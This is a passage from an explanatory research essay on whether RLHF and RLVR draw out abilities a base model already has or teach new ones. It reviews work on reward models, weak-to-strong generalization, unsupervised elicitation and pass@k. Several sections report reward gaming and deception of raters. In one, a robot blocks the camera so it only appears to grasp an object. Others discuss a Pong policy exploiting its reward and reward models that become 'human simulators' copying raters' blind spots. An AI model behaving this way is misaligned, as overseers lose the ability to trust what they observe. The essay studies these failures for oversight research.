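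This is the reverse of Yudkowsky's comparison with the actress, who knows more than the person she plays. A reward model may be capable enough to detect an error and predict that the rater will miss it, but training on the rater's choices doesn't train it to reflect the error in its score. The extra ability makes it imitate the rater's ignorance more accurately. In this sense, a reward model might become smarter than its raters and make the policy trained on it worse.

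Reward models may not have reached this point. In the *WorldPM* experiments, larger models with more training became better at catching planted errors and less influenced by length, which suggests that their judgments were moving closer to the truth as well as to the voters' judgments. But the experiments could test this only with errors that were planted or that an answer key could expose. The dangerous errors that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes are those that fool everyone who supplies or checks the data. The accuracy paradox would also fit this explanation, though a highly accurate reward model can train a worse policy for other reasons.

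Chatbots tend to overestimate how rational people are. This might offer some accidental protection, because a reward model with the same fault would err toward the correct answer. Training on people's actual choices probably reduces that protection by correcting the overestimate, as fine-tuning did for predictions of how people gamble.

### Allowing for raters' mistakes

The most direct remedy is to give the reward model an estimate of how reliable each choice is. Suppose raters value correctness at 1.0 and politeness at 0.8, but recognise correctness with a reliability of 0.4 and politeness with a reliability of 1. The usual formula, which ignores reliability, would put the value of correctness at 0.4. The reward model would then prefer a polite wrong answer to a blunt right one, against the raters' values. If developers know that the reliability is 0.4, they can divide the estimate by it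 to recover the true value.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula along these lines, according to how closely a rater's feedback is likely to match their real preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy and other important qualities than models trained with existing methods did. This supports the idea that raters seem indifferent to facts partly because they have difficulty checking them. The gain depends on the estimate of reliability, which has to come from a source other than the raters' choices.

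Another option is to send each comparison to someone who can judge it. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) tested this on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. Each of four artificial teachers gave reliable feedback on some situations and unreliable feedback on others.

| How the algorithm chose a teacher | Balancing a pole (final reward) | Walking (final reward) |
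|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 | 259 |
| The most expert teacher for each comparison | 756 | 890 |

Each figure is an average of five runs, and the pole results varied so much between runs that only the walking result is clear. Some comparisons also fell outside every teacher's expertise. When the algorithm favoured comparisons between similar behaviours, which were more likely to fall within one teacher's area, the walking score rose further, to 950. But the same rule on its own lowered the pole score to 580, possibly because the comparisons it chose gave the reward model little information.

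These experiments gave the algorithm each teacher's exact level of expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman note that this information would not be available for real people, and suggest estimating it from how consistently a teacher answers similar questions. This would detect a rater who guesses, but it would miss raters who share a misconception, because their answers are also consistent.

Developers can also change the comparisons. For their reward model, Wang, Lee and colleagues generated pairs in which a stronger language model wrote the bad answer and a weaker one wrote the good answer, so that an answer would not be preferred for fluent writing alone. They got the stronger model to write a bad answer by giving it a slightly different question. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers to the original question didn't work.

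## Experiments with supervisors weaker than the model

RLHF began as a way to train machines on tasks that people can judge but can't necessarily perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used it to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. A reward model was fitted to these choices, and the policy was trained in the simulator to score well on it. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

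According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a working backflip, but a much less elegant one than the backflip trained on 900 human comparisons. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show what untrained raters can do. In most of the other tests, the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. In the racing game Enduro, the same kind of reinforcement learning produced a better player with their feedback than with the game's own score, because the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

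The robot's policy started out moving at random, so it had no existing ability for the raters to elicit. It learned by trial and error, and the raters' choices determined which attempts it built on. RLHF can therefore teach a new ability, at least when the policy can easily practise and raters can recognise partial success. The FAR AI commenter's claim that RLHF teaches nothing new was about language models, which begin RLHF with far more ability than this robot had.

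Stiennon and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model could outdo the people whose writing it had first imitated. Raters preferred a small RLHF policy's summaries 61% of the time when comparing them with those Reddit users had written of their own posts. In the same comparison, they preferred the summaries of a model ten times the size, trained only to imitate those users, 43% of the time. Raters gave the top mark to 45% of a larger RLHF policy's summaries and to 23% of the users' own.

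This is a modest kind of superhuman performance, because the model beat ordinary Reddit users who were writing mostly about their relationships. The researchers used thousands of hours of raters' time and could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality human summaries for comparison. A model that imitated careful writers might have closed some of the gap.

### When judging is easier than producing

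Both results depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. A rater who cannot find the factors of 1,001 can still multiply 7 × 11 × 13 and reward the rare attempt that gets them right. The policy can become better at factoring than the rater, even if the rater learns nothing.

For other questions, judging an answer takes as much work as producing it. A rater who wants to check by division that 1,009 is prime has to try all eleven primes up to 31, just as the policy would. A rater who doesn't do this work can only go by how convincing the answer looks.

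OpenAI describes an early experiment in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which misled raters into thinking it was grasping the object. The team solved this by adding lines to the image that helped raters judge depth. In the Atari game Qbert, a policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips shown to raters were confusing and hard to evaluate.

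Raters also have to see the new behaviour as it develops. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

More skilled judges can train better policies. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert's feedback produced better agents than non-experts' on two simulated movement tasks, though each of the expert's results came from a single run. The reward model must also be able to represent what the judges notice. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a one-legged robot learning double backflips from 300 comparisons. The reward model needed information from earlier moments to count the rotations, and the robot did not learn the trick from a reward model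 that scored each moment separately.

### Small models supervising large ones

If models become much more capable than people, raters will often be unable to check their work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) created a version of this problem that researchers can study now, with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

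Each experiment had three parts. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do, which they call the ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

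PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%. The student has recovered 12 of the 24 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also score 60%, for a PGR of zero.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

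| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | PGR with the most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Higher, especially for the largest students |
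| Predicting raters' choices between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points higher |

The researchers used a different method to improve the student on each task. For the language tasks, they changed the loss to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. This raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the difference in size between student and supervisor was greatest. In chess, they used models of intermediate size, each of which learned from the next smaller model and labelled examples for the next larger one. For predicting raters' preferences, they first trained the student to imitate the ChatGPT answers without showing it which ones the raters had preferred.

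The students succeeded partly because they failed to learn their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, a student should learn to copy its supervisor exactly. Some students were already moving in that direction. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every training example once.

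The supervisor's labels seem to have elicited knowledge that the students already had. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the correct answers from a student model's internal activity, and it was right 72% of the time. After they fine-tuned the student on the weaker supervisor's flawed labels, the correct answers were easier to find, and the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82% accuracy.

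### Why predicting raters was the hardest task

A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 10% on predicting raters' choices looks bad for RLHF because RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues conclude that RLHF in its simple form will probably work poorly for superhuman models. They do not settle why PGR was so much lower for reward modelling than for the language tasks.

Part of the reason may be that the "correct" answers in this task were human raters' choices. The ceiling model was trained on those choices directly, so it could learn any preference the raters had for a certain length or tone. A base model has no information about these preferences in advance, and a small supervisor would pass on only some of them. The gap between the student and the ceiling would then include things the student had never learned as well as abilities it had but did not use. The experiment measured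 how well a student recovered the ability to predict raters' choices, and a perfect score would have meant matching a large model trained on those choices. On this reading, a low PGR doesn't show that RLHF fails to elicit superhuman abilities.

The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, so it could not show whether a policy would exploit the student's errors. The best figures for predicting raters, a PGR of about 30% to 40%, required stopping training when the student did best on the true answers, which a developer supervising a superhuman model would not have.

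Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for two other reasons. Their base models had read many human answers to similar questions, so a student could do well by recalling human-level work. Superhuman abilities might also be harder to elicit because no text demonstrates them. To partly address this, they had an old image classifier supervise a newer model that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer model still did much better than its supervisor.

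The other reason is that pre-training had not taught the large models to imitate small ones, but it teaches every language model to imitate people. A model supervised by people may therefore more easily become the human simulator that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes. This creates tension in the FAR AI commenter's argument, because the skill at predicting people that is supposed to make RLHF better at elicitation also makes that failure easier.

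### When a student beats its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a condition under which a student must do better than its teacher. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and measure error as the average squared difference. Their result is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student still differs from the teacher by 0.15 after training, the student's error is at most 0.05. The more the student fails to fit the teacher's labels, the more it improves on them.

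Disagreement isn't always an improvement, so the proof needs assumptions. The student must be able to represent the true answer, and it must fit the teacher's labels as closely as it can. The set of functions it chooses from must also be convex, meaning any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex if developers keep a trained network fixed and adjust only its last layer.

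Suppose, for example, that the right answer for a number x is 2x, the test numbers are −1, 0 and 1, and the student can only multiply x by some constant. One teacher always answers 1 too high, and another always answers 3x.

| Teacher's answers | Teacher's error | What the student learns | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 1 | 1 | 2x | 1 | 0 |
| 3x | 0.67 | 3x | 0 | 0.67 |

The first teacher's answers are always 1 too high. The student can't represent that error, so it drops it and gets every answer right. The second teacher is more accurate but trains a worse student, because the student can represent its rule, "3x", and copies it exactly, including its errors.

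A student gains from a teacher's mistakes only if it can't easily reproduce them. This is a problem for human supervision, because a language model trained on human text may well have internal features that capture what people tend to get wrong. The theorem covers only simple adjustments to a fixed network, and a whole network trained on enough labels could represent nearly any mistake. Charikar and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees limited data.

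Later work extends the theory to the kinds of task language models are usually trained on. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) proves a similar result for classification, with the KL divergence as the measure of misfit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that limits on the student's accuracy come mainly from the teacher and the training objective. The teacher has to perform well on new examples and give well-calibrated probabilities, and the student must not train on the teacher's labels for too long. A model can therefore outperform the less able judges who give it feedback, but their feedback still has to be reasonably good.

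### Labels without a supervisor

If a model has already learned the answers, it might not need a supervisor at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) using internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in which a base model labels examples itself and then learns from those labels.

The method looks for a set of labels that fit together. Suppose the task is to mark solutions to mathematics problems as true or false. ICM scores a set of labels by

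score = α · Σ log P(label | example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where the probabilities come from the base model and α sets the weight of the first part. If the model finds each of ten labels 90% likely given the other nine, the logarithms add up to −1.05. If the labels follow no pattern that the model recognises, each is about 50% likely and the total is −6.93. The method therefore favours labels that follow a rule the model already understands, such as whether a solution is correct.

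Marking every solution "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score penalises contradictions. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be right, and if answer A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally, especially early on, one that lowers it. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

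Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on other labels.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% (correct answers) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognising true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct answers) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
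| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% (individual raters) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct answers) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The result on misconceptions is encouraging because ICM could have chosen labels that marked popular beliefs as true. Those labels would also fit together well, and a model that learned them would be simulating people instead of reporting the truth. For the larger Llama model, the true labels evidently fit together better. But the internet contains many corrections of popular misconceptions, so the result is only weak evidence about errors that nobody has noticed.

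In the test on helpful and harmless responses, a response counted as better if most of a panel of four people preferred it, while the human training labels came from one person per comparison. ICM predicted the panel's preferences better than training on individual labels did. This makes it a better predictor of people, but doesn't show that it has better judgment than they do.

### An ability that people lack

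The blog posts are the most direct test of whether a model can surpass human judges without their help. Five people with extensive reading and writing experience tried to tell which of two posts a man had written, and were right about 60% of the time on the test examples. The model trained with ICM was right about 80% of the time, roughly the same as one trained on the correct answers. No one told the ICM-trained model which posts were by men, so the ability must have come from pre-training.

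This test supports the commenter's argument on a small scale. The model had learned something about the texts' authors that human judges mostly couldn't see, and a simple procedure made that knowledge usable. Clues about an author help a model predict the author's next words, so pre-training gives it far more practice at noticing them than people have had. But guessing who wrote a blog post depends on many slight statistical clues, and models were already better than people at using such clues to predict text. Proving a new theorem or designing an experiment takes a different sort of ability, and this test provides no evidence about it.

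The comparison also put human supervision at a disadvantage. The judges labelled only 48 training examples and got 53.8% of them right, barely better than chance. Training on such labels was bound to go badly, and more accurate judges might have elicited much more of the model's ability.

ICM can't identify a goal that the model's existing knowledge doesn't suggest. In one test, Wen and colleagues pretended to like only poems that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance at judging which of two poems was better, because general knowledge of good poetry wouldn't suggest this preference. A few human comparisons could have revealed it. Raters may therefore still be needed to tell a model what people want, even when the model can do the task without their help.

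Because the tests are public, some of the answers may also have been in the models' pre-training data. Wen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, partly because the base models often did little better than chance when simply asked the questions. That is weak evidence, since a model that doesn't show its skills until someone elicits them might not show its memorised answers either.

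*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats ICM and several related methods, including debate between models, as searches for the set of answers that is most likely as a whole under the base model. According to the paper, the base model gives the best guarantee of any starting point available in practice because it has learned from the largest sample of data. The paper calls the full training process semi-supervised, even though the search uses no labels. Removing the raters makes the result depend more heavily on the people who wrote the base model's training text.

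### What human labels still added

Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on a model much closer to a commercial product. They used ICM with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained an assistant against that reward model. They trained a second assistant against a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a reward model built on the stronger Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison doesn't show which assistant people would have preferred.

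Human labels made more difference when the researchers tested the reward models themselves. With Claude 4 Sonnet, ICM's 5,000 labels produced a better reward model than 512 human labels, but a worse one than 5,000 human labels. On two difficult sets of comparisons, one about chat and one about mathematics, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time.

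The raters therefore supplied something that ICM had not found. They may have taught the model something new, or pointed it to knowledge it already had but which did not stand out when it labelled the examples by itself. The second seems more likely for mathematics, since 5,000 comparisons are very few to learn the subject from. For chat, the labels could have taught the model what Anthropic's raters liked.

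With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than the 5,000 human labels. The more capable Sonnet gained more from good human labels on this test, the opposite of what we would expect if stronger models needed raters less, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human supervision once models are superhuman across a wide range of tasks, because raters would then have less to add.

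## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training shows more directly whether the training taught it something new or drew out what it already knew. If post-training only elicits existing abilities, the base model should also be able to produce the improved answers when prompted well or sampled often enough.

### Assistants from a thousand examples

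In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning, and got a capable assistant. A thousand examples can't contain much medicine or history, so the assistant's knowledge of those subjects came from pre-training. The team argued that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model which format and manner to use with people. Later that year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues got base models to act as assistants by putting a few examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers as evidence that alignment changes only a few of the tokens a model writes.

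These results fit the FAR AI commenter's view that RLHF selects a persona, at least for ordinary conversation, where manner matters a lot. Prompting helps less on harder tasks. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with and without worked examples in the prompt, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

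| Model and prompt | GSM8K (primary-school problems) | MATH-500 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After training, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| After training, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

A few examples improved the base model almost as much as post-training did on the easy problems, but on the harder ones they closed only about a third of the gap between the base and post-trained models.

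Fine-tuning can also change much more than a model's manner. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and tried several kinds of post-training on copies saved during pre-training. Fine-tuning on worked mathematics solutions lowered the model's scores on six tests of other abilities by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. When each problem came with about 23 different solutions instead of one, the fine-tuned model became more likely than one trained with reinforcement learning to solve a GSM8K problem within 8 or 32 attempts. *LIMA* shows that a little fine-tuning is enough to make an assistant, but it doesn't show what more extensive fine-tuning can teach.

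### What the exact solution rules out

The case for elicitation in RLHF also rests on the exact solution for the best policy, π*, which multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and divides by the constant Z(x). Substituting π* into the RLHF objective shows why it is the best:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

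If the right answer outscores every wrong one by the same margin, its odds rise by a factor of e^(margin/β), which is about 148 when the margin is 5β.

| Probability of the right answer before RLHF | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |
| One in a billion | About one in 7 million |

An answer that the base model gives one time in a hundred becomes its usual answer, while one at a billionth remains negligible.

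*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes further and concludes that RLHF cannot extend a base model's capabilities. It defines a model as having the capacity to answer a question if the model gives the correct answer any probability above zero, and it argues that the best policy only reweights the reference model's answers. The logic is sound, but this definition makes the conclusion nearly trivial. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so by this standard a base model can already write every proof that fits within its length limit, and no training could add to its capacity. Exact zeros arise mainly from sampling rules, such as discarding the least likely tokens.

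What limits training in practice is effective support, meaning the answers that turn up within a feasible number of samples. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show how this limit arises in GRPO, a widely used training algorithm. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer pushes the policy in proportion to its advantage:

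advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a group of eight with one right answer, that answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. At a success rate of 1%, all eight are wrong in 92% of groups, which slows learning but doesn't stop it. At a success rate of one in a billion, all eight are wrong in practically every group.

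A reward model usually gives different scores even to wrong answers, so it is less likely to leave the policy without a signal. But when every answer is wrong, the policy learns which errors raters would prefer, and that helps only if those errors are closer to the truth.

A model can learn to solve a problem that it almost never solves at first. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 35% of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 1.3 billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem 12% of the time, even if it never solved that problem during training. The formula doesn't capture this effect because it treats every prompt separately. The claim that reinforcement learning cannot leave the base model's support is therefore true only if support includes every answer with a nonzero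 probability, and in that sense the claim rules out almost nothing. Effective support limits which answers the policy can learn from at a given moment, but training on one problem can widen it for another.

### What repeated sampling reveals

Most comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning use RLVR, in which a program checks the answers, rather than RLHF, which relies on human raters. These comparisons still test whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, and researchers can count correct answers without accounting for raters' preferences.

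The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 test problems. After training, it might have a 70% chance per attempt on 80 of the problems and no chance on the other 20.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 56% |
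| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The trained model is far better on a first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at about 80 attempts. Training made the model reliable on most of the problems, but it lost the ability to solve the rest. If training had instead taught the model to solve problems that the base model could not, the trained model would have stayed ahead at any number of attempts.

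Yang Yue and colleagues used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Models trained with RLVR beat their base models when each had one attempt, but at large k the base models often caught up and sometimes overtook them. The team also examined the reasoning in the answers and concluded that current RLVR mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce.

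Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on 120 problems from AIME, a competition for strong American school students. They trained two Qwen3 base models with GRPO on mathematics problems and drew 512 answers from every model for each test problem.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Qwen3-4B base | Qwen3-4B after RLVR | Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-8B after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 28.3% |
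| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 38.6% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 50.2% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

Post-training almost doubled the smaller model's success rate on the first attempt, but when each version had 256 attempts, both solved the same number of problems. This gives no evidence that post-training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, although the two versions may have solved different ones.

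An ability that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt succeeded. Making the ability reliable is a large practical gain, even if it counts only as elicitation. People had already solved all of these problems, so the test cannot show whether elicitation would make a model better than the best people at solving them.

### A few tokens and a lot of formatting

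RLHF can act like a lower sampling temperature, making a model more confident in answers it already favours. To test whether RLVR does more than this, Zhang and colleagues sharpened base models' probabilities without training them, using a method that favours whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This raised the first-attempt scores of three base models on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, while RLVR raised them by about 13. The method brought no consistent gain on AIME, possibly in part because it made the base model repeat itself and fail to reach an answer more often.

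They then had the base model write each solution, but replaced its most likely next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed given the same text so far. This changed only about 4% of tokens. In other versions of the experiment, they tried to produce the same improvement more simply.

| How the answers were written | Right on the first attempt (AIME) |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
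| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| The same, using the base model's own likeliest token wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed | 18.4% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

A single opening word produced about a third of the gain from training. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but using a rule to insert the word whether or not there was anything to check hurt performance.

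The results with borrowed tokens suggest that the base model could already write most of a solution and went wrong at a limited number of points. But solutions averaged 6,200 tokens, so 4% is still about 250 choices, and three-quarters of the borrowed tokens that the team examined were ordinary words rather than cues to stop and reflect. Choosing what to write at those points is a substantial part of solving the problem, and the base model evidently couldn't do so reliably.

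Borrowing tokens also preserved more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, the combined method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained Qwen3-4B. Some of the trained model's losses over many attempts therefore seem to come from approaching a problem in much the same way each time. In 16 attempts, it produced about 3 different openings, compared with nearly 16 for the base model.

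Du and colleagues studied how training changes a model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into features that people can often interpret. They used the same autoencoder for the base model and every saved stage of training, so they could follow each feature throughout. During a short run of RLVR on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already had some post-training, the features that grew most responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps, while those that shrank responded more to the content of the problem.

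The researchers then added the strengthened features to the starting model's internal activity without training it.

| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After RLVR | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before RLVR, with the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The reward required both a correct answer and the right format. Training more than tripled the score by this measure, but nearly all the improvement came from formatting. The differences in the middle column are well within the margin of error. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise a model's test scores, and gains from formatting may help explain why.

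After 2,000 more training steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the mathematics as well as the formatting. Du and colleagues also found features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. Formatting could be switched on by intervening on the model, but activating the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added.

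Even so, the base model may already have been capable of most of these improvements. In a separate test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the team took 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, the base model solved 23.5% of them on the first attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts.

### Evidence for new abilities

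Other studies have found that reinforcement learning can teach models new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled test the same year in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compute f(g(x)), which they had not learned to do before. The models could also use what they had learned about combining functions in new settings.

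Bansal and colleagues found that this kind of learning can begin early in pre-training. After only 4 billion of its 50 billion pre-training tokens, their model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt. RLVR raised this to about 18% in successful runs and also raised pass@32, though some runs from early copies of the model didn't improve at all. By 10 billion tokens, RLVR alone, which used no worked solutions, did as well on the first attempt as fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by RLVR.

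Their results also suggest that the order of training matters. When RLVR followed fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems, it raised the first-attempt score but slightly lowered pass@32, as in the studies where reinforcement learning only sharpened a model. RLVR raised both scores when applied directly to the base model. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, so there was less to discover through RLVR.

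On harder problems, the gain from RLVR depended heavily on the model's pre-training data. A base model with four times as many parameters scored higher but gained no more. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pre-training substantially increased its gain.

*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, extends the comparison to search agents, which query a collection of documents many times before they answer. The researchers trained GLM 4.5 Air in three rounds to write reports from biomedical papers. The trained model's best of two attempts scored higher than the original model's best of sixteen. Another task was to find a person or thing that fits several clues. The original model failed some of the candidate training questions in all sixteen attempts, and the team left these out of the training. After training, the model could solve 37.2% of them at least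 some of the time, so it must have generalised from other questions.

Part of the improvement on the second task came from better summarising, which an agent has to do when its earlier searches no longer fit in its memory. The original model's accuracy was 44% when it did both the searching and the summarising, and rose to 54% when the trained model wrote the summaries instead. With the roles reversed it was 46%, and when the trained model did both it was 57%. The original model could already summarise, but training made it much better at keeping the information needed for the rest of the search.

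These results don't necessarily contradict those of Yue and colleagues, because both studies sampled far fewer answers. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts and Databricks at 16. Zhang and colleagues' trained 4B model still led by more than eight points at 64 attempts, and its lead disappeared only at 256, so stopping at 32 would have made the lead look lasting.

Chance also accounts for some of the newly solved questions. A model that solves a question 2% of the time will fail sixteen attempts in a row 72% of the time. Without further training, it then has a 28% chance of solving the question at least once in another sixteen attempts. The 37.2% therefore overstates how much the model learned from training, though the improvement in the biomedical reports does not depend on selecting questions the model had failed.

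Cai and colleagues did test models with 256 attempts per problem. They sampled each model many times to find problems it rarely or never solved, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the original model could solve. They briefly fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the process three times. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

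The starting models had failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of these, and the number left unsolved fell to 350. These figures imply that the trained models failed only 38 problems that the starting models had solved, so chance cannot explain most of the change. But the improvement isn't due to reinforcement learning alone. Learning from the teacher's solutions might account for much of it, and the main comparison did not include a model trained only on those solutions.

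Some of the starting scores were also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 20% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. A DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason at length scored only 15%. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on answer length or a required format, probably made the scores understate the models' ability. Part of the gain from the new training may have come from removing that obstacle rather than from improving the models' mathematics.

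### When each result should be expected

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. The paper proposes measuring two things before training. One is effective support for full solutions, which is whether the model ever produces a complete correct answer within a feasible number of attempts. The other is coverage of the primitives, the individual skills a solution needs, which a researcher can test by giving the model each step separately and telling it which operation to perform.

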